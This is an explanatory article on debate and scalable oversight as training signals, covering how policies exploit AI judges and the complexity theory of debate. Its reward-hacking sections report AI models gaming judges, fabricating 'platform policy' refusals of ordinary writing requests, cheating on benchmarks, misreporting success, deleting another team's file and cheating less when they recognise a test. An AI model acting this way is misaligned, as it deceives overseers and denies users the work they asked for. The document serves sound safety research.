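# How debate and interactive verification change the training signal for capable models

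## What a training signal is and how interactive checking alters it

A training signal is a number that determines which outputs a language model becomes more likely to produce as it trains. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. In the simplest arrangement, a single judge reads only the model's answer and scores it. Debate and related methods add another participant, usually an opponent that argues against the answer before the judge scores it. Researchers hope that hearing the objections will help the judge give more accurate rewards, even when the model being trained knows more than the judge.

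Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Debate belongs to a field called scalable oversight. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) describes the field's central problem as how to give a good feedback signal for work that the supervisor can neither do nor check. His example is a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell a sound report from one that merely looks sound, and so cannot reward the right one.

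### The training loop

Each pass through the training loop begins with a batch of prompts from a dataset, such as mathematics problems. The model being trained, usually called the policy, writes an answer to each prompt, and a person, a model or a program scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The loop then repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

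The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the update in a form that comes down to this:

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, θ the policy's parameters, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage, A, is a single number for how good the answer was. If A is positive, the parameters move along the gradient, and if it is negative, they move the opposite way. A is the only information the policy gets about the answer's quality, and it doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

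The advantage, A, is normally a relative score. In one common method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and A is each answer's reward minus the group's average (some versions also divide by the spread of the scores). Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 average 0.5, so their advantages are +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The update makes the answer with a reward of 0.7 more likely in this group, but would make it less likely in a group that averaged 0.8.

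### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The standard version gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The reward model then replaces the people and scores every new answer from the policy, which is the model being trained.

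In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method in which a model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and those comparisons replaced the human ones used in RLHF. Developers can also skip the reward model and turn the judge's verdict on each answer directly into reward. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. This trade is worrying for training because noise tends to average out over many answers, but a bias pushes the same way every time, and a policy can learn it.

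Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, if the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, the policy writes out its working and a final answer. The program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the policy's program on inputs whose correct outputs the developers already know.

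Most work has no such check, or only a partial one. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality and open-ended research as examples, and point out that even coding is only partly checkable, because code that passes its tests may still be impossible to maintain. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so people cannot judge attempts fast enough for training, and a model has to do it instead. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to score the next, so the judge would routinely be weaker than the policy.

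### Reward hacking

All of these scores are stand-ins for what the developers want. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, which is often unavailable. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent that earns a reward of 1 when its unit tests pass might discover that it can edit the test file and rewrite the tests so that anything passes. The program is still broken, but the agent gets its reward of 1, and the next update makes test-editing more likely.

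*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from specification gaming, a broader term for any case where a system satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Reward hacking exploits the scoring mechanism itself. It also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. When the score measures the wrong thing, a policy that has learned to impress a judge may impress it just as well on prompts it has never seen.

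Developers usually defend against this exploitation by maximising the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model. The penalty restrains the exploitation but gives the judge no new information about the answer under review. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process counteracts it. This is a hypothesis, though researchers have measured judges losing accuracy in this way, and debate is one candidate for counteracting the problem.

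### Five design choices

Interactive methods differ in who speaks, what the judge sees, how the players divide the reward, which players the developers train, and what remains at deployment.

In the older form of debate, two models defend opposing answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) assigns each debater its answer in advance, so one debater is always arguing for something false. This setup requires a list of candidate answers, which open-ended tasks don't have. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proposer, Alice, who writes a solution, and a critic, Bob, who argues against it. In a longer version, Alice then writes a rebuttal.

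The usual comparison case is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge questions a single expert, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The person's position in RLHF is much the same, since they cannot simply trust the expert, but the dishonesty may arise without being assigned and the model may be right far more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use is similar, since a user typically reviews one model's answer.

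How much debate proves by beating consultancy depends on the version of consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that the standard version is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. It adds open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, which is closer to ordinary RLAIF. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) use a stricter test, double consultancy, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. There, the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer, side by side. Debate also supplies a case for each answer, so any remaining advantage should come from the debaters' replies to one another.

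What the judge sees varies just as widely. In Michael and colleagues' design, the debaters have read a short story that the judge has not. The judge works from their arguments and at most 250 characters of verbatim quotation per turn. The missing text stands in for the knowledge that a human supervisor of a very capable model would lack. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the judge sees the whole question, Alice's written solution and Bob's critique, but is less capable than the players. Neither the judge nor the other player sees a player's private reasoning. The judge must also rule only on Alice's final answer, which is difficult because Bob may expose a real gap in her argument even when her answer is right.

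The order of speeches matters too. Michael and colleagues have both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, whereas Bob reads Alice's solution before replying, so he can tailor his attack to it.

Kenton and colleagues divide a fixed total reward between two debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, and each debater receives the fraction of votes in their favour, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Because the total never changes, neither debater can gain by helping the other. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge gives the two answers 70% and 30%, the scores are about −0.51 and −1.74. At 80% and 20%, they are about −0.32 and −2.32. The debaters' interests are still opposed, but the total varies, and a debater whose answer the judge considers very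 unlikely receives a large penalty.

Designs also differ in which players learn. Kenton and colleagues train one policy in both roles, with a different prompt for each, and keep the judge frozen. Sharing parameters halves the memory that two separate models would need, but training in one role may interfere with the other. Other designs freeze the critic or train the checker along with the policy. Training the checker gives up the security of a judge whose behaviour doesn't change.

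Usually, only the first answer is used at deployment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard Bob, the critic, and any later turns by Alice, because the debate's only purpose was to make the reward accurate. They therefore accept that Bob may lie, provided that Alice's first answers are correct and aligned, and they compare him to a highly motivated attorney who makes the strongest case he can whatever the facts. *Debate or Vote* (2025) and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) examine a different technique, in which multiple models discuss a question and then vote to choose an answer at the time of use.

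### A worked example of constant-sum reward

Suppose the proposer writes two answers to the same problem. One is wrong but fluent, and the other is correct but plainly written. The critic objects only vaguely to the wrong answer, so the judge gives the proposer 0.7 and the critic 0.3. For the correct answer, the judge gives each of them 0.5. If the critic instead finds the faulty step in the wrong answer and explains it clearly, the judge gives the proposer 0.2 and the critic 0.8 for that answer.

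| | Vague critique | Good critique |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward, wrong answer | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Proposer's reward, correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Advantage, wrong answer | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| Advantage, correct answer | −0.1 | +0.15 |

With the vague critique, the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. The good critique reverses both effects by lowering the wrong answer's reward. The correct answer and its reward are the same in both cases.

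The critic learns from the same verdicts. Its two critiques of the wrong answer earned 0.3 and 0.8, an average of 0.55, so the vague one has an advantage of −0.25 and the good one +0.25. Critiques of the good kind become more common, and the proposer's fluent mistakes stop paying. A single fixed judge offers no such moving target. (Taking 0.5 off every reward would turn the game into a zero-sum one, with 0.7 and 0.3 becoming +0.2 and −0.2. Every advantage would stay the same.)

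But the rewards depend on the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. If the critic invents an error in the correct answer and the judge believes it, the correct answer drops to 0.1 and the critic gets 0.9. The wrong answer, still at 0.2, now scores higher than the correct one, so the update reinforces it. When an audience member asked Michael whether rewarding debaters for winning would also teach them to manipulate, he replied that the method has to rely on the other debater to point the manipulation out. Irving and his co-authors had based their case on a similar condition, which Michael and colleagues phrase as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" and which the formal versions of the debate game try to make exact. In the two-turn form, the critic speaks last, so the proposer cannot refute a false critique and only the judge can catch it.

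## How models learn to exploit a fixed judge

Researchers can seldom tell from the training record alone that a policy is exploiting its judge, because the reward rises whether or not the answers improve. Those who want to catch the problem compare the reward with a second measure of quality kept outside the training loop.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models on data it had labelled. As they optimised a policy against a small model's score, the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose at first and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, which selects the answer the small model scores highest out of n, the true score followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on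 the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data improved the true score, but a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar failure with human judges. Training made answers more convincing to them but not more correct.

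### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the same kind of test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, which also acted as its own judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge saw the question, the answer and any working, but no answer key, and accepted or rejected each attempt. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected answers to the same question. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results.

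On 1,319 test questions, training raised the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, but the share of all its answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The figures after training are averages over three runs. A developer watching only the judge's score would have wrongly concluded that the policy had improved a lot.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by freezing the original judge and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average than those from before, so length doesn't explain the change. They were neatly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic.

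In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the answer key and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's score and the truth barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training algorithm.

### The gap between score and accuracy

A short formula shows where the inflation comes from. Let a be the policy's accuracy. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) correct answers and (1 − a)f wrong ones, as fractions of the total. Subtracting the accuracy, a, from the sum of these gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth:

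gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, the share of correct answers (a) was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.651 of wrong answers (f) and rejected 0.036 of correct ones (m). The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. The second term is tiny because this judge rarely rejected a correct answer, so nearly all of the gap consists of wrong answers that it accepted. In the first of the three runs, training raised f to 0.906 and left a and m almost unchanged, for a gap of about 0.72, and the average over all three runs was 0.735.

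Since f cannot be more than 1, the gap can never be more than 1 − a. A policy that is usually right has few wrong answers to pass off, however gullible the judge. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap that training produced in several settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
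| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by switching off the models' reasoning mode and making them reply in a fixed format, to imitate a policy working at the limit of its ability. When the 4B model could reason, it got about 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap shrank to 0.086. The figure of 0.735 is therefore not an estimate for ordinary training on grade-school maths. But even in the third row, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. This did little damage because the model gave few wrong answers, and it would do more on harder tasks, where wrong answers are more common.

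Zhou found the same weakness in code without suppressing any reasoning. A 1.7B model wrote programs for 120 recent problems and judged its own work. Before any optimisation, about 30% of the usable programs passed hidden unit tests, and the model accepted about 45% of the faulty ones. When Zhou generated 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge rated highest, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

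The outcome varies between models and between runs of the same model. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five training runs inflated the judge's score. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, apparently because it was a stricter judge from the start, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers. Zhou suggests using the judge's starting false-positive rate times 1 − a as a warning sign, which developers can compute before training.

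### Why adding judges did not help

One defence is to use several judges from different developers and accept an answer only if all of them do. Zhou tried this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. After training, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the first run and 65% on average over three runs.

The policy had trained only against the Qwen judge, whose false-positive rate was 91%, yet the Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92% and the Llama judge's from 48% to 57%. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would accept about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The panel accepted about 55%. So most of its failure comes from tricks that carried over from one judge to the others, and the remaining 8 points come from the judges' tendency to make mistakes on the same answers.

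Zhou argues that a judge with no answer key can only score how plausible an answer looks. If judges broadly agree about what looks plausible, training that makes wrong answers look better to one judge will also make them look better to the others. Zhou proves that, under this assumption, wrong answers that convince every judge can't be rejected by any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

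A bigger judge did only slightly better. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward was worse, because the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

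### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had more success by changing the order in which the judge works. The plain judge had a false-positive rate of about 0.89. Telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure lowered the rate only to 0.719 on the same questions. In the commit-first version, the judge still sees the policy's answer but must write down its own before comparing the two, and it accepts only if they match. This change lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012.

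Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently arrives at the same wrong answer, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 0.07, and the measured rate was lower because two wrong answers seldom match. The rate of 0.719 is about ten times that limit. A judge that solved the problems independently could not have reached it, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its work, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

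The method also prevented the hacking when it served as a training reward. Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and over three short runs it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's maths accuracy stayed flat.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of solving the problem before judging. In the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens and reason before answering, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256, so some of the improvement in those runs may come from the extra work.

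A more serious limit is that the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge was right 93% of the time and the policy about 20%, because only the policy had to answer without reasoning. Scalable oversight is about the reverse case, where the policy is more capable than the judge. If the judge solves only 30% of problems, the ceiling on false positives rises to 70%. The judge would also reject most correct answers, since it would rarely reach them itself, and the policy would earn its reward by agreeing with a judge that is usually wrong.

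The code experiment shows the start of this decline. With 16 programs to choose from, committing first cut the 8B judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227. It increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge, most of whose own solutions were wrong. The method works best when answers can be checked for an exact match, which isn't possible for an essay or a research plan. Zhou describes debate as a separate mechanism that might expose errors, but did not test it. Kenton and colleagues tested debate against a single-player baseline that exploited its judge.

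### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether the reward on open-ended tasks is harder to exploit when the judge reasons at length before giving a score. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large judge. The researchers then trained policies against each small judge on general instructions, such as writing requests, and checked the results with the large judge.

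Training against any judge that scored without reasoning ended in clear reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while the large judge's scores for the same policies fell. A bigger training judge only delayed the decline. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, fastest somewhere after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so the policies appeared to be improving.

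Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from the policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found the same strategy throughout. In one example, a user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

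The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers side by side. In creative writing, the policy beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored 86% on them. The attack was weaker in policies built on the two Qwen models, which did not match the first policy's benchmark results.

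Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict these results. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the large judge slightly more closely than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two produced very different policies. Imitating the large judge's reasoning seems to matter, because reasoning judges that had never seen it led to ordinary hacking, in which the large judge's score falls. Perhaps the judges that imitated it also picked up its blind spots, so that whatever fooled them fooled it too. The experiment also exposes a weakness in using one model to audit another, since the policy hacked the auditor as well as the judge. Zhou's answer key did not have this weakness because it was a list of numbers, which persuasive writing could not change.

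### Reward hacking in current models

Evidence about the most capable models is less direct, because outside researchers usually test a finished model and don't see the rewards used to train it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they had not misunderstood what users wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links exploits more closely to training. Exploit rates across 13 frontier models ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and a comparison of sibling models showed much higher rates after reinforcement learning.

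Cheating rates can be far higher when a task offers an easy shortcut. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models had looked up published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, the same kind of gap between score and truth that Zhou measured. Instructions and threats of failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked.

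In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports were based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test is small, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests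 itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Low rates like these may partly reflect models that recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to take a shortcut, which it did in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, well above their 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls the results very tentative. Some of the remaining cheating was also easy to miss. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the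 reports of cheating at first looked like grader errors.

How developers set up a task also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

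The rate appears to be lower in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent had to convert a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't convert, and then reported that it had converted the whole set.

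## What the mathematics of debate guarantees

The judge that best resisted exploitation in Zhou's experiments solved each problem itself, which a judge weaker than the policy can't do. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers another approach. In an interactive proof, introduced in 1985, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover can have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

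For example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend is right every time if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

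### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the verifier two provers that compete. Their game works as follows:

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each player states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Each player tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

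In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each player picks the objection most likely to win, so the judge hears one line of argument from a huge tree of possible ones, not everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can see who won a professional game without being able to evaluate the moves.

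The mathematics of debate describes an ideal case in which both players make the best possible moves. The guarantees depend on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and whether this holds is an empirical question for each setting.

### Why two players reach further than one

To measure how much debate expands the range of problems a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve alone. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that the program can check. For example, a school timetable that meets a long list of constraints may be very hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a program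 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes all of P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

If a single prover supplies evidence x for a question q, the answer is yes when

∃x H(q, x) = 1

where ∃ means "there is". This is NP, and Irving and colleagues liken it to ordinary reinforcement learning, where one model produces work that the judge must be able to check. If Bob may then reply with y, the condition becomes

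∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∀ means "for every". Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more symbols in alternation, with an ∃ for each of Alice's moves and a ∀ for each of Bob's, and the whole formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can take this form with a polynomial number of moves. With optimal play, therefore, Alice wins exactly when the true answer is yes, and the judge only has to run H once, on the one debate that took place.

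The same paper illustrates this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. The judge makes her split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
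| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 27 is prime, 28 is not | 27 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her previous one, so if her total is false, at least one of them must be false too. After five splits, she has to defend the claim that 27 is prime. The judge notices that 27 is 3 × 9, and Bob wins. The judge has checked five additions and one number, and never learns how many primes there are. If Alice had said 11, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one split.

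### Why human judgement calls for an opponent

Verifying answers to PSPACE problems doesn't require an opponent. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one prover is enough if the verifier can ask it random questions, as the colour-blind person did. But his method rewrites the whole computation as algebra, and nobody can do that with human judgement. Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that Shamir's result no longer holds when the computation can consult an oracle, while the debate result still holds.

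Suppose a contract of 10,000 clauses is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every clause. A lone prover can hide one bad clause, and a verifier who checks 100 clauses at random has a 99% chance of missing it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the contract can point the verifier to that clause.

A single prover can still work when the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers changed. The verifier can then rely on spot checks, and one of Chen and colleagues' protocols needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. They consider single-prover protocols worthwhile because debate requires two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, which developers may not have. Many tasks could be made robust through repetition, for instance by asking several people the same question, but the contract can't be, because one bad clause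 can ruin it.

### The 2018 image experiment

Language models were too weak for proper debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing lit pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only 4 or 6 of them. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones.

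The judge, trained on randomly chosen pixels, identified 59.4% of digits from 6 such pixels and 48.2% from 4. With debate, the correct digit won 88.9% of games with 6 pixels and 85.2% with 4. In these games the dishonest player had to name its false digit at the start, which made lying much harder. Without that requirement, and with any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest player, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4.

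The experiment did not train the players. A search program chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, which approximates optimal play, and a trained model might not play as well. Some of the improvement over random pixels may have come from the honest player choosing informative ones, which would help the judge even without an opponent. The successful lies clustered on a few digits (a 4 passed easily for a 9), so the players had found the judge's particular weaknesses.

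### Making honesty affordable

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true counts to pick the false half each time. The best method that Irving and colleagues knew of for computing them took roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, or about 10^30 steps for 200-digit binary numbers. Alice can make up a total without computing anything. If Bob can't compute the counts, he has to guess at every split, and if Alice knows the true counts, she can keep her error in only one half each time. His chance of following the error through 200 splits is then practically zero. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power.

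Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed games in which a debater can be honest using a feasible amount of computation. They consider a task with T steps, some of which need human judgement, and assume that a person could check the result by going through every step. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge examines only that step and the earlier entries it depends on, consulting a person if the step needs one.

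In the proof, a record with no wrong steps ends in the right conclusion, so if Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob can find a wrong step by doing the task once himself. If Alice did the task correctly, every step passes, and Bob loses whichever step he challenges, even if he has unlimited computing power. An honest player therefore does little more work than the task itself requires, and the number of human judgements is the same whether the task has a thousand steps or a billion.

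This version lets the judge open Alice's record at any point without reading the rest. Another version doesn't need the full record. Alice states what the computation's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until one step remains, much as in the prime-counting game. The table compares the resources required, ignoring constant factors. S is the amount of memory the task uses and l is the length of a question asked of a person.

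| Version | Honest player's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full written record | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full record, people disagree | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row is for questions that people answer differently. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any with a clear flaw. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge polls people about that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

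If nobody objects, a random draw using Alice's probability settles the step. Each player supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the game uses the fractional part of their sum, so neither can control the draw alone. Without a fair draw, Alice could choose a series of outcomes that were each plausible but together led to an extremely unlikely result. The 2018 paper had left this problem open.

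K measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors in those probabilities. If every probability is off by at most 0.001, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most K × 0.001. In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, and the method saves nothing. It reduces the work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. By the theorem, this number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is far too large to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using somewhat different constants.

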